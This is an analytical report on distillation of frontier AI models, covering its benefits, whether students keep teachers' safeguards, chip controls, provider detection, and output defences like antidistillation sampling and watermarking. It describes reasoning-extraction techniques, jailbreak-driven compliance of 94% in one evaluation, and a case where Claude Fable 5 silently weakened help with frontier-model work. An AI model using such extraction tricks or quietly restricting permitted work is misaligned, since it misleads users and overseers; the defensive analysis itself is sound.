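CNAS offers a better argument, though the prices in the table weaken it considerably. It reasons that the accused companies are technically skilled and compete in a ruthless market, so distilling on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the benefit did not justify the expense. But a lab that can buy 32 billion tokens for under a million dollars, or for less through resellers who use stolen cards, needs only a small benefit to justify the purchase.

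CNAS also observes that few companies in China supply expert-written data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the labs get this material elsewhere. This argument is more persuasive, though the shortage may be temporary. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand because the business is easy to enter. It predicts that ending distillation would set some labs back for a while, especially independent ones, which lack the user data that large technology companies collect.

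Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the main factor. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued that several other factors are at least as important, including genuine innovation by Chinese researchers. She also said that US companies are exposed to hacking and to insiders who leak research secrets.

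DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample to the agencies' claim than it first appeared. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in February but makes some of China's strongest models. However, Anthropic later attributed over 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and the February count did not include anything DeepSeek might have taken from other providers.

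Lambert's technical argument is harder to dismiss. In reinforcement learning, the student model needs its own attempts to learn from, and the teacher's answers cannot replace them. The lab has to generate these attempts with its own computing power, and this accounts for most of the computation. As labs devote more computing power to this stage, Lambert argues, the examples copied at the start matter less to the final result.

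A teacher can still grade the attempts. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that this makes distillation more important to performance. Lambert replied that such grades are unreliable and that a model like Claude Fable 5 is too expensive to use for grading. CNAS gives a reason to think Thompson may be right about some tasks. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language requires a very capable grader. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

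Contrary to the agencies' claim, Lambert also considers Fable 5 too recent to have had any likely effect on Kimi K3.

A student model can surpass its teacher, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took reassurance from the accusations, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Anthropic owned both models, so the case shows only that surpassing a teacher is possible. A Chinese lab would have to add a great deal of its own work to do the same.

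The evidence therefore supports a real but uneven gain, mostly in early post-training, and does not justify the word "core". Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call for sanctions on the distillers but concede that the size of the gain is "unclear and disputed". They also worry that Washington will mistake abilities gained through distillation for ones China developed independently, and so overestimate China as it overestimated Soviet missile production during the Cold War.

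### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 has become a test of these claims because it seemed to show that Chinese labs could match American ones cheaply. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data.

The figure in the V3 report is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It covers the official training run and, as the report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and most of the cost of owning a large cluster of chips. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget is therefore a mistake, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

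Adding the price of distilled data would hardly change the figure. A fine-tuning set as large as R1's would cost $160,000 at $25 per million tokens, or less than 3% of the total. To double the figure, DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 220 billion tokens at that price. The agencies may instead mean what it cost OpenAI to build the model that generated the data. That cost is relevant to who paid for DeepSeek's progress, but it is not an expense that DeepSeek left out of its accounts.

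DeepSeek responded to part of the accusation in the version of its R1 report that *Nature* published in September 2025. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pre-train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such data in the last phase of pre-training.

### Do students lose the teacher's safeguards?

In its February post, Anthropic claimed that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, but it reported no test of this. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House claimed in an April memo that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols". The White House was describing a decision by the developer, whereas Anthropic's claim would make the loss of safeguards a side effect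 of distillation.

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and run separate filters that block some requests and answers. A distilled model cannot learn the filters, because they are not part of the text the original model produces. It can learn to refuse from the original model, but only if the distiller trains it on refusals. A distiller who wants a model that writes better code has little reason to ask about weapons and may discard any refusals in the answers.

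The few relevant measurements are mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text than the base models they started from, so some restraint transfers. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They used the data behind Alpaca, mostly harmless instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on a set of answers written by humans weakened its refusals about as much, which suggests that the cause was fine-tuning in general and not distillation.

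DeepSeek's safeguards appear weak. In a 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, a version of R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation cannot show whether distillation contributed to this weakness, because DeepSeek also decided how much safety training to give its model.

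Anthropic's own evidence suggests that this decision matters a lot. A developer that can train its models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, as Anthropic infers DeepSeek wanted to, can also train them to refuse to help with weapons. If it publishes the weights, however, users can remove those refusals with further training, as they can with any open-weight model. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to test whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them, and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same dangerous abilities.

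The danger that Anthropic describes is still real if a lab distils a dangerous skill without adding safeguards. Wildeford and Bearman expect American companies to respond by relaxing their own standards, since some of them judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of other models.

### Distillation and chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but distillation still gives Chinese labs a way to use American computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of an expensive query, because an American model solves a hard problem once and the Chinese team can train on the solution many times. CNAS adds that this leaves the lab's own scarce chips free for other work.

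Anthropic nevertheless concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress does not prove that the controls fail, because the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. This argument depends on evidence that distillers gain a lot, and that evidence is thin. Chinese labs may also have progressed because the controls leave many chips within their reach. According to the House Select Committee on China, Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

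Anthropic's other argument is that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". This is weak as a claim about extraction, since the provider's chips generate the answers. Training on those answers doesn't take much computing either. The V3 report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens of pre-training. At that rate, one pass over 32 billion tokens would take a model of V3's size under 6,000 chip-hours, or about 0.2% of V3's whole training run.

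The argument is much stronger for everything else a competitive model needs. A distiller still has to pre-train or find a base model, and then pay for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most computing power, so labs short of chips are unlikely to make up the difference with better ideas. Lambert concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than restricting distillation, which he thinks is almost impossible to prevent completely.

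But chip controls also give labs a reason to distil. Lambert observes that Chinese labs have more money than chips to spend it on, and that accessing a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. The US government announced further chip restrictions on 16 November 2026. If Lambert is right, American providers should expect more distillation attempts as a result.

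## How can a provider detect and limit extraction?

A provider can act at several points between a customer opening an account and receiving an answer. It can turn away customers from some countries, check identities, cap usage, scan requests, compare accounts with one another, and hide part of what its model writes. These access-level defences control who may use a model, how much they may use it, and what the provider shows them.

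### Opening an account

Anthropic's first barrier is its refusal to sell Claude in China, which stops a lab that applies in its own name from a Chinese address but not one that buys through a reseller. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some intermediaries also automatically disguise the details that would show who sent a request. The restriction is still useful because Anthropic can close an account because its user is in China, without proving what the user does with the answers.

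The agencies also want providers to verify identities more strictly. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Such checks make each false account more expensive, which matters to a reseller who needs 20,000. They don't help against a stolen API key, because it belongs to a genuine customer.

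### Limits on use

Providers limit how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time, but a distiller can stay under any limit by spreading the work over more accounts. The accounts that Anthropic counted in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, and those in Alibaba's campaign between April and June averaged about 1,150. Some accounts were no doubt far busier, but a programmer whose coding agent works all day could reach either figure within days. A limit low enough to stop the average distiller's account would therefore also stop many honest customers.

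The pattern of use is better evidence of extraction than the total amount of use. The indicators in the agencies' advisory, which Help Net Security summarises, all also have innocent explanations.

| Indicator | Why it suggests a distiller | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | Software or a large team is sharing the account | An agent that works overnight |
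| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | A flat monthly fee is cheaper than paying per token | One very heavy user |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum | A reseller puts each new account straight to work | A company moving over from another provider |
| Many accounts behaving alike | One program distributes requests among them | Students on the same course |
| A sudden change in identifying metadata | The account has changed hands | A new computer or a trip abroad |

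The subscription indicator matters because providers sell access both by the token through the API and by subscription for a fixed monthly fee. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an individual subscription carries as much traffic as a large company would, the provider has good reason to investigate, though the traffic doesn't show whether the user is training a model.

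### Scanning the requests

A classifier is a model that sorts requests into categories, and a provider can use one to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones. It works best when a single request reveals its purpose, for example when someone asks Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. But most of a distiller's requests look like normal work. Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A real analyst might send the same prompt, so it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

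The providers' newest classifiers focus on attempts to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude, cuts data harvesting* reports that Anthropic introduced a two-stage classifier for this purpose. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company calls the system "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons, and claims that it wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

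OpenAI has published test results for its combination of model training, classifiers and API restrictions. It had six models try to extract hidden reasoning and let them adapt to the system's responses, OKDiario reports. When the reasoning came from an earlier request, the average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, according to OpenAI. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the test itself. It also changed both the model and the safeguards, so the figures don't show how much the classifiers contributed.

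A low success rate does not rule out extraction. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, half a million attempts would yield about 1,000 traces, enough for a training set the size of s1's. The provider therefore also has to notice who is making the attempts.

### Why one signal is not enough

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 990 distillers but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest accounts. Only 9% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers, so banning them all would lose the provider about ten honest customers for each distiller.

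The detector is good, but honest accounts outnumber distillers by 999 to 1. A flag is 99 times as likely on a distiller's account as on an honest one, and multiplying this by the starting odds gives the odds that a flagged account belongs to a distiller:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} = \frac{99}{999} \approx \frac{1}{10}.$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum that Anthropic claims, the detector would flag 999 honest accounts, and about half of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. But Anthropic's figure appears to refer to requests rather than accounts. If the detector wrongly flagged one request in a thousand at random, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that banned customers for a single flagged request would soon ban most of its busiest ones.

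A second, independent signal of the same quality would help a great deal. If the provider acted only when both signals flagged an account, it would catch 980 distillers and wrongly accuse about 100 honest accounts.

Pooling evidence across accounts helps even more. Suppose the provider can sort its accounts into groups of 20 that share a payment method or send requests at the same times. The distillers' accounts form 50 groups and the honest ones 49,950. The provider acts only when its original detector flags at least five accounts in the same group. An honest group has about a 1.4 in a million chance of reaching that threshold, so the provider would most likely accuse no honest groups (the expected number is 0.07). It would almost certainly catch all 50 of the distillers' groups. Even if the detector flagged only half of the distillers' accounts, the provider would still have a 99.4% chance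 of catching each group.

The calculation assumes that honest accounts trigger the detector independently, but twenty employees who use the same overnight testing tool would all trigger it together. The provider also has to work out which accounts belong to the same group. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

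Grouping is nevertheless well suited to detecting distillation, because a distiller who spreads requests over thousands of accounts gives the provider thousands of chances to connect them. In OpenAI's July case, each user sent too few requests to reach any usage limit.

### What to do with a suspect

The simplest response is to ban accounts. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, Asianet Newsable reports. OpenAI bans whole networks at once so that distillers get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) compares this to guilt by association, since one exposed account can get every connected account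 banned. The main risk of banning accounts as a group is that a mistaken link cuts off many customers at once.

Distillers also learn from a ban that the provider has noticed them. The agencies say that the distillers' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Providers therefore have reasons to use milder measures, such as capping a suspect's usage. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. This makes repeated attempts expensive for a distiller who pays, but a reseller with a stolen card passes the charge to the card's owner. Honest customers also pay for requests that the filter blocks by mistake.

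The provider can instead answer suspicious requests with a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests that its classifiers associated with distillation, and promised to tell users each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic described another set of safeguards only in the model's system card, not in the launch announcement. These made Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for instance at building pre-training systems, and Anthropic did not tell users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the same part of the system card. WinBuzzer (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguards visible.

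Those safeguards targeted anyone building a rival model, by whatever method, but the same objection applies when the target is distillers. An honest user who doesn't know about the restriction will blame the model, and an evaluator will publish a score that is too low. Three months later, the agencies nevertheless recommended sending suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. They also recommended an output-level defence, altering the answers themselves.

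Keeping a downgrade secret may achieve less than the agencies hope. They report that the most advanced distillers test the quality of the outputs they receive to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers rarely do, so they might take longer than the distillers to notice a downgrade.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers restrict access to reasoning traces even for customers they don't suspect of distillation. Google used to display Gemini's traces but quickly hid them, and Lambert suggests in Interconnects that it probably did so for fear of distillation. The API for Claude never shows the raw trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers see a summary, or by default on many models nothing, and pay the same for the reasoning either way. A summary lets a customer follow the general approach but omits the detailed text that a student model would learn to imitate.

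Hiding the trace is hard because Claude has to see it again later. When a program holds a long conversation with Claude through the API, it sends back the whole conversation at every turn. Anthropic wants Claude to see its earlier reasoning as well, so it gives the program an encrypted copy, called a thinking block, which the program stores and returns and only Claude can read. Anthropic explains in its help page *Preserved thinking* that someone who edited the part of the conversation preceding a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The company calls such edits a common and publicly documented technique in illicit distillation.

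### Anthropic's autumn 2026 measures

Anthropic's "preserved thinking" change ties each block of Claude's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. When a developer sends a block back, the API checks that the earlier messages, the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the list of available tools are unchanged. If any has changed, the API returns an error instead of processing the request. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

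On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found distillation-related abuse most concentrated among new accounts. Exempting older accounts spared existing customers a sudden change, but left any distiller with such an account unchecked on those four models.

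Anthropic also allows a block to be used only by the model that wrote it or a newer one, according to its *Migration guide*. Without this rule, a distiller could pass the newest Claude's reasoning to an older model, which has weaker protections, and try to extract it there. On four of its recent models, Anthropic also restricts each block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. This makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

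None of these rules applies to Claude's final answers, its code or its marks for a student's work.

Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. It bases this estimate on "early evidence" that 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens are being extracted on its own platform. That count would also fall if distillers collected answers instead of reasoning traces, moved to another provider, as KultureGeek notes, or extracted data in ways Anthropic no longer recognised. No outsider has audited the estimate. It is good evidence that the known ways of obtaining Claude's traces have become much less productive, but it does not justify Anthropic's broader claim, in its short description of the post, to have reduced "the rate of distillation" by more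 than 90%.

### Costs for legitimate users

Honest developers routinely rewrite conversations. A program may insert the current time into its standing instructions at each turn, remove an old reminder, or replace the beginning of a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the help page, explains which of these edits now invalidate the reasoning that follows. Removing the affected blocks keeps the program running but can make Claude write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers alternatives to most of these edits and says that leaving the history unchanged lowers costs because the API can reuse earlier processing. This only partly compensates developers who have to rebuild a working product.

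The provider loses revenue too. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens from malicious networks. At $25 per million tokens, the price used earlier for Claude's output, each trillion would be worth $25 million, or less if much of it was cheaper input.

Identity checks require customers to hand over personal documents, and account grouping requires the provider to compare customers' payments, locations and habits. Both intrude on the privacy of the great majority of customers, who are not distilling anything. Restricting thinking blocks to one account helps protect privacy, because the blocks can contain private information and the restriction makes it harder for someone with a leaked transcript to read the reasoning inside.

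When providers hide a model's full reasoning, researchers lose material that they could once use freely. A project like s1 would now need an open-weight teacher or a provider's permission. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model's reasoning supports its answer has to rely on a summary that the provider controls.

Evaluators face a further difficulty because their work looks much like distillation. They send thousands of similar questions on a narrow subject, often from a new account and through the night. To address this, the agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. That works for evaluators the provider knows. But some evaluators deliberately use ordinary accounts to see what ordinary customers get, and identifying themselves would let the provider treat them differently.

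## Can answers be made useless for training, or traceable?

Access-level defences do not alter the model's final answer, so a distiller who gets past them can train on it. Output-level defences change the text. Some aim to make it poor training material while keeping it useful to a reader. Others leave a statistical mark that shows up in a student model trained on the text, so the provider can detect the distillation afterwards.

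### Choosing tokens that harm a student

At most points in a sentence, a language model has several acceptable ways to continue. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) uses that freedom to pick continuations that would make a student model worse. The provider cannot know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It must also choose a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and measure the proxy's error on it as a loss $\ell(\theta_P)$, where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's parameters.

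For each token $x$ that the teacher might write next, the method estimates how the loss would change if the proxy took one small training step on that token:

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P).$$

Here $p(x;\theta_P)$ is the probability that the proxy gives the token and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse at mathematics. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

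$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right),$$

where $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. When $\lambda$ is zero the teacher writes normally.

Calculating $\Delta$ exactly would take a training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and his co-authors found a shortcut. They work out once the direction $g$ in which a change to the proxy's parameters raises its loss fastest, and make a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly that way. The shifted copy is a little worse at mathematics. If it finds a token more probable than the original proxy does, training on that token would push a student in the same bad direction. Apart from a constant factor, this gives

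$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\varepsilon},$$

which needs only two runs of a small model for each token written.

The researchers tested antidistillation sampling with a Qwen model as the proxy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which spoils the training data by making the text worse in general. To push the student below the accuracy it had before any distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher solved only 20% of the problems. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still solved 70%.

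That is much better than 20%, but few customers would accept it from a model that normally solves about 90% of such problems. The writing also gets worse. One sample at roughly this strength, answering a problem about a painter's sales, opens by repeating the word "fiber" several times and apologising for being unable to help with "painting charges", then solves the problem correctly. A distiller could easily spot and discard text like that.

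### Rewriting the working

Later methods let the teacher solve the problem normally and change only the explanation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) give the finished reasoning to a second model and instruct it to rewrite the text. They found the instruction by automated search, in which one model generated candidates and the researchers scored each by how much it harmed three small proxy students. The highest-scoring instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that obscures the reasoning for non-specialists.

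*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough way to rewrite the explanation. A small model first reduces it to a list of abstract steps, noting which steps depend on which. A simple program then merges steps at random into blocks of up to four. Finally, the teacher turns the merged list back into prose, with instructions to write densely and leave out the intermediate derivations. The original final answer goes on the end unchanged, so the teacher's accuracy cannot fall.

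Both groups used the same teacher as Savani and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with each defence. For students, these are the scores after training on normal text and on altered text. Li and colleagues supplied the figures for both antidistillation sampling and their own method. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

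| Defence | Tasks | Teacher | Llama student (3 billion parameters) | Qwen student (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K | 90.7 → 71.7 | 66.3 → 28.4 | 74.2 → 38.9 |
| | MATH | 73.2 → 56.5 | 15.7 → 10.1 | 44.3 → 24.6 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50.8 → 33.8 | 30.1 → 19.4 | 31.3 → 20.6 |
| Trace rewriting | GSM8K | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 | 74.9 → 13.6 |
| | MATH | about 22 points higher | 15.4 → 8.2 | 44.2 → 13.7 |
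| Answer-then-Edit | GSM8K | 90.7 → 90.7 | 66.3 → 19.0 | 74.2 → 11.2 |
| | MATH | 73.2 → 73.2 | 15.7 → 8.7 | 44.3 → 12.5 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50.8 → 50.8 | 30.1 → 9.0 | 31.3 → 12.0 |

Trace rewriting appears to improve the teacher only because the rewriting model, which had 120 billion parameters, corrected the smaller teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, so the tests that used a teacher and rewriter of the same size are more relevant. When both had 7 billion parameters, the Llama student's score on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 30.2%, and when both had 120 billion, it fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed in either case. The defence still works under these conditions, but its effect is smaller.

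Ma and colleagues also claim that stronger students lose more performance, which would help providers worried about well-resourced labs. On GSM8K, the strongest of their three main students did lose the most points, but it also had the highest score after normal distillation. The three students lost 80%, 85% and 82% of their respective scores, which is no evidence of a trend. All of these students are also far smaller than the models that Moonshot or Alibaba train.

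Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. Li and colleagues found that DOGe, an earlier defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, left the teacher's writing largely natural. But Ma and colleagues found long runs of repeated phrases in the output and gave DOGe the lowest quality score of any method they tested.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right. A customer who asks for the working usually wants to check it or learn from it, and these defences work partly by making that difficult. When Li and colleagues only reduced the explanations to skeletons, the Qwen student's score on GSM8K fell from 74.2% to 48.3%. Much of the protection therefore comes from removing information that human readers also use. Li and colleagues reported that their method reduced the naturalness of the writing by at most 6.2%, against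 27% to 47% for antidistillation sampling. But they used a language model to rate how natural the text was, not whether anyone could follow the solution.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects against distillation about as well as rewriting them. Ma and colleagues trained students on the final answers alone, and in five of six comparisons these students did even worse than those trained on rewritten traces. They conclude that a distiller cannot get around the defence by discarding the rewritten traces. The result also means that a provider that already hides its traces would gain little by rewriting them. Rewriting makes more sense for the summaries and worked solutions that customers still see.

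These defences do little to protect code. With a mathematics answer, the provider can keep the short final result and obscure the rest, but it cannot make a program much harder to learn from without making it worse to use. The same is true of a record of an agent completing a task, or a grade for a student model's attempt.

The defences also require extra computing power. Answer-then-Edit roughly doubles the processing needed for each answer, although it is still faster than antidistillation sampling. The published results in the table cover only students trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes whether the protection survives reinforcement learning, the next stage of training.

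### How a watermark reaches the student

A watermark leaves the answer useful to everyone, including the distiller, and relies on the provider detecting the copy later. In the simplest kind, the provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division changes as the text goes on and looks random to anyone without the key. The provider slightly raises the score of every green token, so green tokens make up more of its model's text than the 50% expected by chance.

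A student trained on the text picks up a weaker version of this bias. For example, if the teacher chose the green word "meetings" after "overlapping" more often than it otherwise would have, and the red word "appointments" less often, the student's choices shift in the same direction, but by less. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named this effect radioactivity and introduced a test for it.

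Favouring green tokens changes what the model writes and can lower its quality. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a method that avoids this by replacing the randomness a model uses anyway. A model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. Here, the secret key and the preceding tokens assign every candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of

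$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is its ordinary probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would in a normal draw. Only someone with the key can see that the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $R_v$. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, the researchers found no quality difference that people could perceive.

The watermark is weak wherever one next token has nearly all the probability, because the key then has little influence on the choice. This is probably true of routine arithmetic and much computer code, so the watermark too may be weakest on some of the material that distillers want.

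Providers already use such watermarks for other reasons, such as identifying AI-generated text. Google uses SynthID in Gemini. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

### Testing a suspect model

The test starts from a null hypothesis, that what the suspect model writes has nothing to do with the provider's key. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple version for green and red tokens. The provider shows the suspect $n$ pieces of text, lets it write one more token after each, and counts the share $g$ that are green. If the null hypothesis is true and half the vocabulary is green, the share should be close to 0.5. The probability of a share at least as high as $g$ is then at most

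$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}.$$

Suppose 52% of the suspect's tokens are green. With 1,000 tokens the formula gives $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 tokens it gives $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. A provider willing to accuse one innocent model in a thousand would need 8,635 tokens. If the student had inherited only half as much bias, so that 51% of its tokens were green, the provider would need about 34,500. Halving the bias quadruples the number of tokens needed, so a faint mark takes a lot of text to detect.

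The pieces of text must all end differently, because the same ending always produces the same green half, and repeating it would count the same evidence more than once. The provider must also ignore green tokens that the suspect copied from the text it was given. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) applied the test with such precautions to a model with no watermarked training data. Across 24 sets of over 1.5 million tokens each, the $p$-values averaged about 0.5, as expected by chance.

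Some watermarks can nevertheless make it look as though a model was trained on the provider's output when it wasn't. With WaterMax, the teacher writes several versions of a text and keeps the one that happens to carry the strongest mark. Its tokens are still ones that any similar model would be likely to choose. When testers show a suspect model this text and ask it to predict each next token, it will therefore often predict green ones even if it never trained on the provider's output. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) obtained a $p$-value of one in a million for a model that had not trained on the watermarked text, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 for ordinary green-list watermarks.

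Xu and colleagues made the mark easier to inherit by using a proxy, much as Savani and colleagues do, to find the green tokens that a student is most likely to absorb. They then trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, they detected 55% of the marked students, against 24% with ordinary green-list marking. At this strength of marking, the teacher solved only 67% of the GSM8K problems, so they expect a provider to mark only requests that it suspects of being distillation. The mark also fades if the distiller mixes in unmarked text.

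Chang and colleagues have a stronger test that works with watermarks that don't reduce quality. They collect answers from the suspect model and calculate the direction in which training on those answers would push a small reference model. They do the same for the teacher's text, once with the real key and once with each of, say, 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used. After removing the directions that unrelated models have in common, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely each key's direction matches the suspect's. If the suspect wasn't trained on the teacher's answers, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

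They tried this on 1,200 student models distilled from a 14-billion-parameter teacher on mathematics problems. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older test. This is a large advance, but the new test still misses more than half of the students in the three-token case. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not distilled from the teacher, and it applies only to the subject tested.

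Ma and colleagues tried planting a meaningless statement instead, such as "x137 = 666", in a tenth of the teacher's explanations. If a suspect model completes "x137 =" with 666, it was probably trained on those explanations. With 20 test questions they detected at least 99% of the distilled students, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. But they ran only 100 trials for each setting, so even where they saw no false alarms, the true rate could be up to about 3%. The method also puts false or irrelevant statements into customers' answers.

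### What a mark proves

A positive test is good evidence that the suspect trained on text carrying the provider's mark. It does not show who obtained the text or whether they broke any terms. Customers publish answers on websites and in code repositories, and other developers collect those pages for pre-training. DeepSeek has said that this is how OpenAI's answers got into V3's training data. The more widely a provider uses one key, the more plausible this explanation becomes, because more of its model's published answers carry the same mark.

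A few marked pages among trillions of tokens should leave a much weaker mark on a student model than fine-tuning on millions of marked answers. The strength of the mark therefore gives some indication of how much text a lab took, but it is a poor measure because it also depends on the student's size and the fine-tuning method, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains.

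A provider could narrow down the source of copied text by giving a group of suspected accounts a separate watermark key. If a lab's model later carried that mark, the text must have come from those accounts. It would be hard for the lab to claim that it had found the text on the open web unless someone had published the accounts' answers, but it could still have bought transcripts from a reseller. The provider would need account records or other evidence to connect the lab with the purchase, and a court would want that evidence too.

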